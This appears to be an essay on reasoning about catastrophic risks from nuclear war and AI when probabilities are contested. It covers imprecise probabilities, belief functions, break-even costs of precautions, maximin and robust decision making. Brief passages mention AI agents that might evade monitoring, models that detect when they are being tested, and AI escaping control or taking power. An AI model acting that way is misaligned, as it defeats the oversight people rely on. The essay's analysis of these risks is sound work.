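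Knowing only the broad routes is often enough to design a safeguard. American officers look for confirmation from a second type of sensor before they escalate an alarm. This helps catch false alarms caused by the Moon, sunlight and faults that nobody has thought of, because a single cause will seldom produce the same false reading from a satellite and a radar at the same time. Developers who monitor AI agents for any unauthorized action are trying to do something similar. Their task is harder because a capable AI system might try to evade the monitoring.

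Every alarm and crisis since 1945 has stopped before a nuclear attack, so experience has taught people about ways a nuclear war might begin but very little about what would happen next. Scientists first seriously proposed in the early 1980s that smoke from burning cities might cool the planet and ruin harvests. By then, nuclear weapons had existed for almost forty years, and governments had planned in detail how to use thousands of them without accounting for what may be their deadliest effect.

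## Ranges and belief functions in place of a single number

Someone who can't defend an exact probability of catastrophe might prefer to give a range, or to say separately how much evidence there is for a catastrophe and against one. Two well-known arguments suggest that a rational person's beliefs always amount to single probabilities.

### What the arguments for one number prove

Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti based their argument on betting. Suppose a woman will buy or sell tickets that pay £1 if there is a nuclear war by 2045, and tickets that pay £1 if there isn't. If her prices are 30p and 80p, a bookmaker sells her one of each for £1.10. Exactly one of them will pay, so she loses 10p whatever happens. If her prices are 30p and 60p, the bookmaker buys one of each from her for 90p and collects £1, so she again loses 10p. She avoids a guaranteed loss only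 if the two prices add up to £1.

If ticket prices obey all the rules of probability, no combination of bets at those prices can lose money in every case. By the bettor's own probabilities, each ticket is worth exactly its price, so any combination of bets has an average gain of zero. A combination that lost money in every case would have an average gain below zero.

The argument shows only that her prices must be *coherent*, meaning consistent with each other. Prices of 30p and 70p are coherent, but so are 1p and 99p, because each pair adds up to £1. Someone who guessed the 30p is as safe from a guaranteed loss to the bookmaker as someone who has studied every crisis since 1945.

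The argument also assumes that she will buy and sell at the same price, which most traders won't do. Suppose she would pay at most 10p for a war ticket and would sell one for no less than 40p. Selling a war ticket for 40p has the same effect as buying a no-war ticket for 60p, so she would pay at most 70p for a pair of tickets that always pays £1. Nobody can guarantee her a loss, even though her prices correspond to a range of 10 to 40 percent rather than a single probability.

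The American statistician Leonard Savage started from preferences instead of prices, and assumed that preferences follow several rules. For any two options, a person either prefers one or likes them equally. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If two options have the same result in some circumstances, that result should not affect the choice between them. Savage called this rule the *sure-thing principle*. In 1954 he proved that anyone who follows all his rules chooses as if they had one probability for each event and always took the option with the best average result.

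Savage's theorem is also about consistency, so one person can give AI catastrophe a probability of 0.1 percent and another 10 percent while both follow every rule. Some people also dispute the rule that you must either prefer one of two options or be indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a third possibility, being undecided. Suppose you can't choose between £100 if someone uses a nuclear weapon in war by 2045 and £100 if AGI exists by 2030. If you valued the two bets equally, adding £1 to either would make you choose it. If you still can't choose, you are undecided, and the theorem does not apply to you. Each consistent way of filling in your missing preferences would give one set of probabilities, but the preferences you have don't determine which set.

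### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no single probability can explain. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. You draw one marble and win a prize if it has the right colour.

| Choice | Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| First | Red | 1/3 |
| First | Blue | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Second | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
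| Second | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people choose red in the first case and "blue or yellow" in the second. If r, b and y are their probabilities for the three colours, the first choice implies that r is greater than b. The second implies that b + y is greater than r + y, so b is greater than r, which contradicts the first. The choices also break the sure-thing principle, since a yellow marble loses under both bets in the first case and wins under both in the second.

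People may choose this way because they prefer known odds to unknown ones, or because they suspect a trick. Someone who fears that the organizer has rigged each bet will expect few blue marbles in the first bet and few yellow ones in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some experiments found the pattern less often than researchers usually assume.

A person who dislikes the unknown mixture can also remove its effect by tossing a fair coin to choose between betting on blue and betting on yellow. The chance of winning is then half of b plus half of y, which is 1/3 whatever the mixture. But nobody can do this with a real danger, because a society can't toss a coin to decide whether it will lose or gain from a nuclear war.

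### A committee of probabilities

An *imprecise probability* is a set of probability functions used in place of a single function. Each function gives every claim an exact probability and obeys the usual rules of probability. Philosophers compare the set to a committee whose members have different opinions and all revise them by Bayes' rule. The lowest and highest probabilities that members give a claim form a range. For Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red a probability of 1/3, and the probabilities for blue run from 0 to 2/3.

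Estimates from earlier sections can be written this way. Hellman's range for nuclear war, a third of a percent to 3 percent a year, comes to between 28 and 95 percent over a century if the rate stays constant. Carlsmith's low and high values give a range of 0.1 to 40 percent for the chance that AI systems permanently take power by 2070. Although the events and periods differ, the nuclear range is wider in percentage points, at 67 compared with 40. The AI range is wider only as a ratio, since its top is 400 times its bottom. If a probability is canonical, like an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth, all reasonable members of the committee assign it similar values.

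The set contains more information than the range. Suppose three members assign nuclear war a yearly risk of 0.3, 1 and 3 percent, and each assigns double its usual risk during a crisis. The ranges are 0.3 to 3 percent in a normal year and 0.6 to 6 percent in a crisis. They overlap, so someone who saw only the ranges couldn't tell that every member assigns a higher risk to a crisis.

Ranges are most convincing when their limits follow from what people know. If two events have probabilities p and q and nobody knows how they are connected, the probability of both lies between these limits:

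max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

Suppose two safety arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. If we don't know whether they share a mistake, the chance that both are wrong is anywhere from zero to one in a thousand. Those limits follow from the rules of probability, whereas Carlsmith had to choose his low and high values by judgement. Someone who can't defend an estimate of 5 percent may find limits of 0.1 and 40 percent just as hard to defend.

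### Turning down a certain gain

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities. He admits that a range seems natural for an event such as a nuclear attack on an American city this century, but objects that nobody can explain how someone with a range should act.

His argument uses two bets, and the same amounts can be used in an example about a government preparing for AGI. Measure A helps only if AGI arrives after 2035, and measure B helps only if it arrives by then. Each costs £10 million and saves £25 million if it helps. The probability of AGI by 2035 is x.

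| Purchase | AGI by 2035 | No AGI by 2035 | Average gain (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | +15 | 15 − 25x |
| B | +15 | −10 | 25x − 10 |
| Both | +5 | +5 | 5 |

A government with an exact probability will want A if x is below 60 percent and B if x is above 40 percent, so it will always buy at least one. If its range for x is instead 10 to 80 percent, A is worth between −£5 million and £12.5 million, and B between −£7.5 million and £10 million. A natural rule allows the government to decline anything that has a negative value somewhere in the range. It could then decline A, then B, and miss the certain gain of £5 million from buying both.

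Elga considers several repairs. The government could act on the middle of its range, 45 percent, but then it might as well have had an exact probability. It could narrow its range to 60 to 80 percent after declining A, but declining a purchase is not evidence about AGI. Or it could treat declining both as irrational even though declining either alone is allowed. Elga objects to this last repair because the costs and benefits of B are the same whether or not the government was offered A, so the earlier offer should not affect whether declining B is rational.

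One reply is that the government can look ahead. *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (Mahtani, 2016) works through the case where the government judges each option by its lowest average gain within the range. If it has bought A, buying B guarantees 5, while the lowest average gain from declining B is −5, so it will buy B. If it has declined A, the lowest average gain from buying B is −7.5, compared with 0 for declining, so it will decline B too. A government that foresees this knows that buying A leads to 5 and declining A leads to 0, so it buys A.

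In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga conceded that his argument does not refute this rule. He added that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, a strange demand for a rule of rational choice. Mahtani also argues that people whose probabilities are ranges bet unpredictably, so they can't be sure what they will do next. This is a realistic worry for governments, because a different minister may make the next decision.

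Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga gives no argument for his principle beyond its intuitive appeal. A slightly weaker principle is compatible with at least one well-known rule for choosing with ranges, though not with the most permissive ones. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) also think that Elga assumes too much and that people whose probabilities are ranges can choose reasonably.

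Even if every rule for acting on a range had some defect, the evidence might still not support an exact number. A government can also avoid the loss by considering both measures in the same budget. Elga's example is still a good reason not to use a wide range as an excuse for refusing one measure after another.

### Ranges that never move

Someone who knows nothing about an unprecedented danger may want to start with the full range from 0 to 1. This seems modest, but it can make learning impossible, a problem that philosophers call *belief inertia*. If a committee member starts at p and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of L, Bayes' rule takes that member to:

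Lp / (1 + (L − 1)p)

Suppose the evidence is 1,000 times as likely if an AI catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

| Starting probability | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 50% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

Every member has become more worried, but the committee's range is still 0 to 100 percent, because for any probability you name, some member started low enough to end there. If the committee had started with a range of 1 to 90 percent, the same evidence would have moved it to between 91 and 99.99 percent.

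Evidence can widen a range. Suppose you know nothing about a claim, so your probability for it ranges from 0 to 1. Someone who knows whether it is true covers the markings on a fair coin, then writes whichever is true, the claim or its denial, on the heads side and the other on the tails side. Before the toss, your probability for heads is 50 percent. The coin lands with the claim facing up, so it landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Your probability for heads must now match your probability for the claim, so it also ranges from 0 to 1.

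The severity of belief inertia depends on who sits on the committee. Suppose its members all use Davidson's formula for AGI, and their probabilities of success in the first year range from 0 to 1. After 70 years of failure, the committee's range for the next year is 0 to 1/71, or 1.4 percent. The upper limit has fallen because all these members learn from failure. If the committee also includes members who hold 50 percent so firmly that 70 failures hardly affect them, the upper limit is still close to 50 percent.

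Defenders of ranges usually reply that nobody should start with the full range. The statistician Peter Walley regarded the full range as a trivial model of complete ignorance, and thought that slightly narrower ranges could still lead to useful conclusions. Others would remove from the set any probability function that had given a very low probability to what then happened. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) argues that inertia does not affect a large class of imprecise probabilities.

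These replies are hard to combine with the idea that the set should include every probability function compatible with the evidence. Vallinder examines this version of the theory in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers the problem quite general. Records of outbreaks rule out many extreme opinions about epidemics. For a technology nobody has built, there may be no evidence that rules out a starting probability of 0.01 percent but allows 1 percent. A forecaster who excludes the lower figure anyway is making the kind of unsupported choice that the range was meant to avoid.

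### Counting the faces of a die

*Belief functions*, developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, keep the evidence for a claim separate from the evidence against it. Lohn (2026) recommends them for AI risk in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He illustrates them with a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank.

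- **Belief** is the share of the evidence that supports a claim. Only one face certainly has a star, so your belief in rolling a star is 1/6.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after removing the evidence against the claim. Two faces certainly have no star, so the plausibility is 4/6.

Your belief in a star is 1/6 and your belief in no star is 2/6. The remaining gap of 3/6 is the unseen part of the die. Unlike degrees of belief shown by betting odds, these beliefs need not add up to one. A person who had to name a single probability for a star might use the faces they had seen and say 1/3.

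The die is an easy case because we know it has six faces. Nobody knows how many possible outcomes AI has, so an expert has to guess how much of the evidence is missing, which is as hard as estimating the size of a catch-all.

Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. He divides the first number by the sum of the first two to get a probability. The three numbers can show differences that are not visible in the probability. An expert with [0.25, 0.75, 0] and one with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both get 25 percent, but plausibility, which is certainty of catastrophe plus ignorance, is 0.25 for the first and 0.997 for the second. The method assumes that the missing evidence would divide in the same ratio as the known evidence. Splitting the missing part equally would instead give the second expert a probability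 of about 50 percent.

He then combines two imaginary experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident in an AI catastrophe. Suppose first that they are certain about the rest, so their numbers are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]:

1. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe with 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
2. They conflict with a weight of 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.
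3. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales what is left, which gives a belief in catastrophe of 0.03/0.71 = 0.042.
4. A rival method, Yager's rule, treats the conflict as ignorance. Belief stays at 0.03, and plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

The results are very different if each expert's remaining belief represents ignorance, or if an analyst treats both experts as only 30 percent reliable.

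| What the other 85 and 80 percent mean | Dempster: belief, plausibility | Yager: belief, plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | 0.042, 0.042 | 0.03, 0.32 |
| Ignorance | 0.32, 1 | 0.32, 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but experts 30 percent reliable | 0.078, 0.58 | 0.076, 0.59 |

The same opening statements of 15 and 20 percent lead to beliefs from 0.03 to 0.32. This spread is a good reason to ask experts what they mean, and it gives little reason to trust any single row. Both rules also require the experts to have independent evidence, which two people who have read the same papers about AI don't have. For such experts, Lohn suggests a kind of averaging that gives a belief of 0.052 in the last case.

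Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist, showed how badly Dempster's rule can handle strong conflict. Suppose one doctor gives a patient a 99 percent chance of meningitis and a 1 percent chance of a brain tumour, while another gives 99 percent to concussion and 1 percent to a tumour. The doctors agree only on the tumour, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999, which makes a tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Bayes' rule would give the same answer if we took the doctors literally, because each ruled out the other's main diagnosis. Yager's rule assigns the 0.9999 to ignorance instead, which is more sensible but gives the patient little help. Such conflict is a real danger when combining estimates about AI, where confident experts hold rival theories.

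### A number with its evidence attached

A simpler alternative from risk analysis is to give a probability and rate the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) report some consensus that people find this combination more informative and trustworthy than a probability with other kinds of uncertainty judgement.

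For the die, "1/3, from three of the six faces" contains the same information as a belief of 1/6 and a plausibility of 4/6, since we can work out either from the other. For AI catastrophe, "5 percent, weak evidence" is less informative than 0.1 to 40 percent, because a reader can't tell from "weak" whether 40 percent is still reasonable. Lohn's two extra questions, how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one, also add information that a single rating leaves out. Two experts could both call their evidence weak when one has almost none and the other has a lot of conflicting evidence.

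A range is harder to score than a single number. If no catastrophe happens, the Brier penalty for a range of 0.1 to 40 percent is anything from 0.000001 to 0.16, depending on which value in the range we use. A forecaster can also make a range harder to prove wrong by widening it.

A forecaster who gives a single number can show how much evidence is behind it by saying how far new evidence would move it. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and a second coin has never been tossed. By Laplace's rule, both have a 50 percent chance of heads on the next toss. If each then lands heads once, the figure rises to 50.5 percent for the first coin and 67 percent for the second. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10 percent could likewise state in advance what their estimate would be after a particular warning sign, and others could later check whether their new estimate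 matched.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this can't justify a preference for betting on the tested coin, since a bet on the next toss is worth the same with either coin. The difference between the coins does matter to someone who can wait before betting, because a few tosses could change the odds on the untested coin a lot.

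## Deciding when the probabilities are not agreed

People who disagree about the probability of a disaster may still agree about what to do, because every estimate they find plausible can lead to the same choice. To check this, we can work out how probable the disaster has to be for a precaution to be worth taking, and see whether the estimates are all above that probability or all below it.

### Break-even probabilities

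Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L. A measure costs C and prevents, on average, a share s of the loss. Without the measure, the average loss is pL. With it, the average total is C + p(1 − s)L. The measure is worth taking when C is less than psL, which means:

p > C / (sL)

The table applies this to three measures against an AI disaster that would cost £1 trillion. All the figures are invented.

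| Measure | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Break-even probability | Average gain if p is 0.1% | Average gain if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report and investigate AI incidents | £20 million | 10% | 0.02% | £80 million | £9.98 billion |
| Delay the most capable systems | £5 billion | 50% | 1% | −£4.5 billion | £45 billion |
| Ban the research | £100 billion | 80% | 12.5% | −£99.2 billion | −£20 billion |

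Someone who puts the probability at 0.1 percent and someone who puts it at 10 percent should both want incident reporting and reject the ban. They disagree only about the delay, and to resolve that they need to agree only on whether the probability is above 1 percent. Two people who put it at 3 and 10 percent already agree on that, so they should make the same decision about the delay.

The formula uses only the average loss, so it treats a one in a thousand chance of losing £1 trillion as no worse than losing £1 billion for certain. A country that could not recover from losing £1 trillion may reasonably pay more than £1 billion to avoid that risk.

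People can also disagree about s, the share of the loss that a measure would prevent. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher's essay, argues that we should act if there is even a 1 percent chance that within a decade we will build technology we can't be confident humanity would survive. A commenter replied that safety work would still achieve little, because nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist. If incident reporting prevented 0.01 percent of the loss instead of 10 percent, its break-even probability would rise from 0.02 percent to 20 percent. The choice depends on the probability of harm, p, multiplied by s, so a thousandfold disagreement about s matters more than a hundredfold disagreement about p.

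Most surveys of experts have covered only p. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on human-caused epidemics also collected estimates with and without safeguards, and the median specialist's estimates imply an s of roughly 73 percent.

### Looking only at the worst case

Some rules for choosing don't use probabilities. We can compare them using invented scores out of 100 for three policies in three possible futures.

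| Policy | AI is harmless | AI has faults that people can fix | AI is very hard to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Test and monitor | 85 | 70 | 5 |
| Ban | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Under *maximin*, a government finds the worst outcome of each policy and picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The lowest scores here are 0, 5 and 30, so it picks the ban.

The main objection to maximin is that it compares options only by their worst outcomes. The government would pick the ban even if AI had only a one in a trillion chance of being hard to control, and even if carrying on scored a million when AI is harmless. The choice also depends on which futures somebody has listed. Suppose we add one in which other countries ignore the ban and build dangerous AI first. If the ban scores 0 there and testing scores 5, maximin now favours testing.

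A related rule applies maximin to a range of probabilities, ranking policies by their lowest average result within the range. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object in *Tough enough?* that this gives the most extreme probabilities too much influence. If two policies do equally badly under the most pessimistic probabilities, the rule treats them as equal, even if one does much better under moderate probabilities. If that policy did slightly worse under the most pessimistic probabilities, the rule would favour the other one.

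*Precautionary principles* are more selective. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. To apply this, a government has to decide whether the threat is credible, whether the damage would be serious enough, and whether a measure is cost-effective. Judging cost-effectiveness again requires C, s and a rough idea of p. Stronger versions instead require the people who want to go ahead to show that what they propose is safe.

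The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the stronger versions of the precautionary principle can forbid every option, because precautions have dangers of their own. Banning AI research might delay a treatment for cancer, and nobody can prove that it wouldn't. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids this by limiting maximin to cases where people lack reliable probabilities, some options have outcomes they could not accept, and they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option secures. The last condition is the hardest to apply to AI, because many people who want to build it care a great deal about the gains.

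### Trying policies in many futures

Around 2000, researchers at RAND developed *robust decision making*, in which analysts use a computer to test policies in a large number of possible futures and find out where each one fails. Mogensen and Thorstad describe how Robalino and Lempert used it in 2000 to study climate policy:

1. They built a model in which many different energy users make decisions that affect the economy, which then affects their later decisions.
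2. They chose three policies to compare: a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and both together.
3. They used data and theory to limit the inputs. Some had a single value, such as 280 parts per million for carbon dioxide before industrialization, and others had a range. There were far too many combinations to test, so a search program picked 1,611 to represent them.
4. They identified the five inputs that mattered most, and varied those while holding the others at their averages.
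5. In each future they measured a policy's *regret*, which is how much worse it did than the best policy for that future.
6. They searched the full set of combinations for futures that contradicted their conclusions. If analysts find any, they can design new policies and start again.

Robalino and Lempert found that combining the tax with subsidies can work better than the tax alone if energy users have different preferences and either the new technologies become cheaper as more people use them or people learn about them by trying them. They then did a break-even calculation with two probabilities instead of one to work out which beliefs would favour each policy. The combination was better for anyone who thought that severe climate damage and departures from textbook economics were both at least moderately likely.

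In the scores for AI policy, the largest regret is 50 for carrying on, 25 for testing and 70 for the ban. Testing is the best policy in only one of the three futures, but its score is always within 25 of the best.

Looking for failures can be useful even if nobody ranks the policies afterwards. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of planning a flood wall, where a first round of analysis might suggest a layout that nobody had considered.

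The main difficulty is that analysts need a model that connects policies to results. Robalino and Lempert could draw on measurements and economic theory, but no tested model predicts how a given rule would change the chance that an AI system escapes control. A program can simulate thousands of futures and still miss the one that happens if the model can't represent it. A further problem, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, is that scenarios without estimates of likelihood can't help people weigh one danger against another. The paper's survey of the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine industries found that all of them combine probabilities with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. AI developers can't yet give strong guarantees like these because they don't understand well enough how their systems work.

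### Choosing what is good enough

People who use robust decision making often recommend *robust satisficing*. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) defines this as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

The answer depends on the threshold for a satisfactory score. At a threshold of 50, testing is satisfactory in two of the three futures, carrying on in one and the ban in none. At 25, the ban is satisfactory in all three. At 90, only carrying on is satisfactory in any of them. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance from the method's developers on how small a regret has to be to count as satisfactory, and presume that decision makers must set their own threshold.

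They also doubt that anyone can defend robust satisficing by its record. The method is recent, it is meant for decisions whose effects will take decades or centuries to appear, and studies of it look at how officials use and perceive it today. Its appeal comes from the intuition that the best policy under someone's best guess might be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change leaves many probabilities open, but still recommends making a best guess and choosing the option with the highest average result.

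Mogensen and Thorstad's first worry is that robust satisficing may rely on the probabilities it is meant to avoid. With a threshold of 50, testing succeeds in two of the three futures, and its probability of success is also two in three if the futures are equally likely. Counting probabilities instead of futures leads to a similar problem, because weighting the probabilities equally amounts to believing their average.

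They suggest replying that if a set of probabilities describes one person's undecided state of mind, no member is the correct one, so the share of members that favour a policy is not a probability. They aren't sure this will persuade people, because researchers in the field often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct one to know. They find the problem harder to avoid when analysts count futures, because exactly one future will happen. This seems right, but the problem affects only the ranking of policies. Analysts who find a future in which a policy fails still learn something about the policy, whatever weight they give that future.

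Their second question is why anyone should look for the policy that is most often good enough, rather than the one that is most often best. They compare the choice to an election in which each probability in the set has a vote. Suppose 60 percent of the voters prefer a mixture of taxes and subsidies, and 40 percent prefer a tax alone. If each votes for a favourite, the mixture wins. But if a second mixture with a slightly larger subsidy joins the ballot and takes half of the first one's votes, the tax wins with 40 percent against 30 and 30, although most voters still prefer either mixture to it. If voters can approve of every policy they find acceptable, most of those who like one mixture will also approve of the other, and the tax loses.

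Mogensen and Thorstad consider this a strong reason to count which policies are good enough for each voter. It works only if the threshold is loose enough for voters to approve of more than one policy, so the choice of threshold matters here too.

### Does ignorance favour carrying on?

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues from deep uncertainty that we should go ahead with AI. Nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea what they would change, and he thinks nobody can foresee AI's longer-term effects either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", meaning that we should treat every specific scenario, including the end of humanity, as fairly unlikely. He says people who argue about the subject for long enough become pessimists because it is easier to describe how everything falls apart than how it holds together.

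He adds that nobody can choose to keep the world as it is. Most living Americans have known only American dominance and slow technological change, and he expects at least the slow technological change to end, whatever happens to AI. In his view, rejecting AI would bring upheaval without AI's benefits, and waiting might let China set the terms. He still supports research on making AI safe and has funded some.

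In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander replies that Cowen has reasoned from "we have literally no idea how it could go" to "it'll be fine". He thinks people made the same mistake about when advanced AI would arrive. Things sometimes happen soon even when nobody had any idea how long they would take.

Alexander's criticism applies to the first half of Cowen's argument. Many unlikely scenarios can add up to a substantial probability. If there are fifty ways to lose control of AI, each with a 0.2 percent chance, and only one can happen, the total is 10 percent. Cowen is less agnostic than he recommends, since he expects the good effects of AI to outweigh the bad considerably. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the* points out that Cowen uses the difficulty of foreseeing long-term effects to dismiss technical arguments about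 immediate ones. An engineer can tell that a reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society.

The second half of Cowen's argument is better because it compares two options. If the chance of disaster is 3 percent with AI and 2 percent without it, giving up AI lowers the chance by only one percentage point. If AI would prevent more disasters than it causes, giving it up raises the chance. But we would need estimates of both chances to know which case is true, and Cowen says nobody can make them.

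The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more damage a failure could do, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that called concerns about extinction from AI "fearmongering narratives". An emergency room accepts many false alarms so that it sends home as few people with heart attacks as it can. Convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake in a criminal court, so the court accepts that some guilty people go free. Price thinks we should treat AI risk the way an emergency room treats possible heart attacks, so people who want to dismiss the danger carry the heavier burden of proof.

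Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned that its rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while the engineers Richard Feynman asked estimated about 1 in 100. The fleet lost two shuttles in 135 flights. For AI, Price suggests that the risk should be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about 1 in 10 million. If a disaster would kill all 8 billion people, this comes to 800 expected deaths, close to the limit of 1,000 that Ord and colleagues used for particle colliders. But the airline figure is per flight, and Price doesn't say whether his limit applies to each AI system, to each year or to the whole future.

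Price considers the objection that, if an imagined loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of it would be reason to forbid almost anything. He replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answers the objection only for someone who gives those estimates some weight. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider the estimates too unreliable for policy, could still call them speculation.

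The size of the loss also matters less when a precaution could cause many deaths. Suppose the loss is the death of all 8 billion people, and a government would spend £2 million to save one life. The break-even probability for the £100 billion ban falls from 12.5 percent to about 0.0008 percent, so everyone whose estimate is between 0.1 and 10 percent should support it. If the ban would also cause 10 million deaths by delaying medical discoveries, the break-even probability rises to about 0.16 percent. That is above the lowest estimate of 0.1 percent, so the disagreement about the probability matters again.

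Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, disagrees with Price about the burden of proof. He argues that people who fear destruction by AI need a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state. He and Price could both be right, because Price mainly argues that we should take the risk seriously, while Cowen objects to coercion. Investigating a danger costs little, so a low probability of harm can justify it, but a ban requires a much higher probability.

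### Resilience and acting early

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor look for policies that would be worthwhile whichever view of AI is right. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give people time to adapt. They recommend *resilience*, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, over trying to prevent every disaster. Their proposals include better defences against cyberattacks, reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more research on how people use AI, all of which would be useful even if AI never threatens to escape control.

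They oppose keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, because this concentrates power and creates single points of failure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that a small number of models already support services in health care, finance and education, so one fault could cause failures in all of them at once.

Resilience is less useful against harm that nobody can undo. People can repair a power grid after an attack, but they can't recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control. Even for lesser harms, a precaution may work only if people take it in time. For example, once a company publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and the company can't take them back.

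Suppose the £5 billion delay prevents half of the £1 trillion loss if a government imposes it before a company publishes the weights, but only a twentieth if it waits until afterwards. Waiting then raises the break-even probability from 1 percent to 10 percent. A government that waits for proof may find that the probability has risen but the measure is no longer worth taking. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that drastic measures themselves do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. That is a reason to choose early measures that are easy to reverse, such as delaying a release.

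Bengio and colleagues call this problem the *evidence dilemma*. They warn that governments that act too early may adopt measures that don't work or do harm, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. They do not recommend any policy.

A rule can go out of date. For example, some governments decide which AI models need stricter oversight based on how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since found ways to make models more capable by using more computing power when people run them, which the rule doesn't measure. A government that relied on the rule alone could miss a dangerous model.

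Governments that wait for better evidence may not get it. Companies keep much of what they know about their AI models private, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to call for safety evaluations and incident reports. These measures could produce evidence that is useful to a government whether it later tightens or relaxes its rules.

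Some AI companies have tried to avoid choosing between acting now and waiting. In 2025, twelve of them published or updated documents saying what they plan to do if their models reach certain thresholds of danger, for example restricting who can use them. People who disagree about how soon a model will reach a threshold can still agree on what should happen when it does. Bengio and colleagues find that the documents cover different risks and define the thresholds differently. They also find little evidence of how well such practices work. A company will also act on its plan only if its tests detect the danger.
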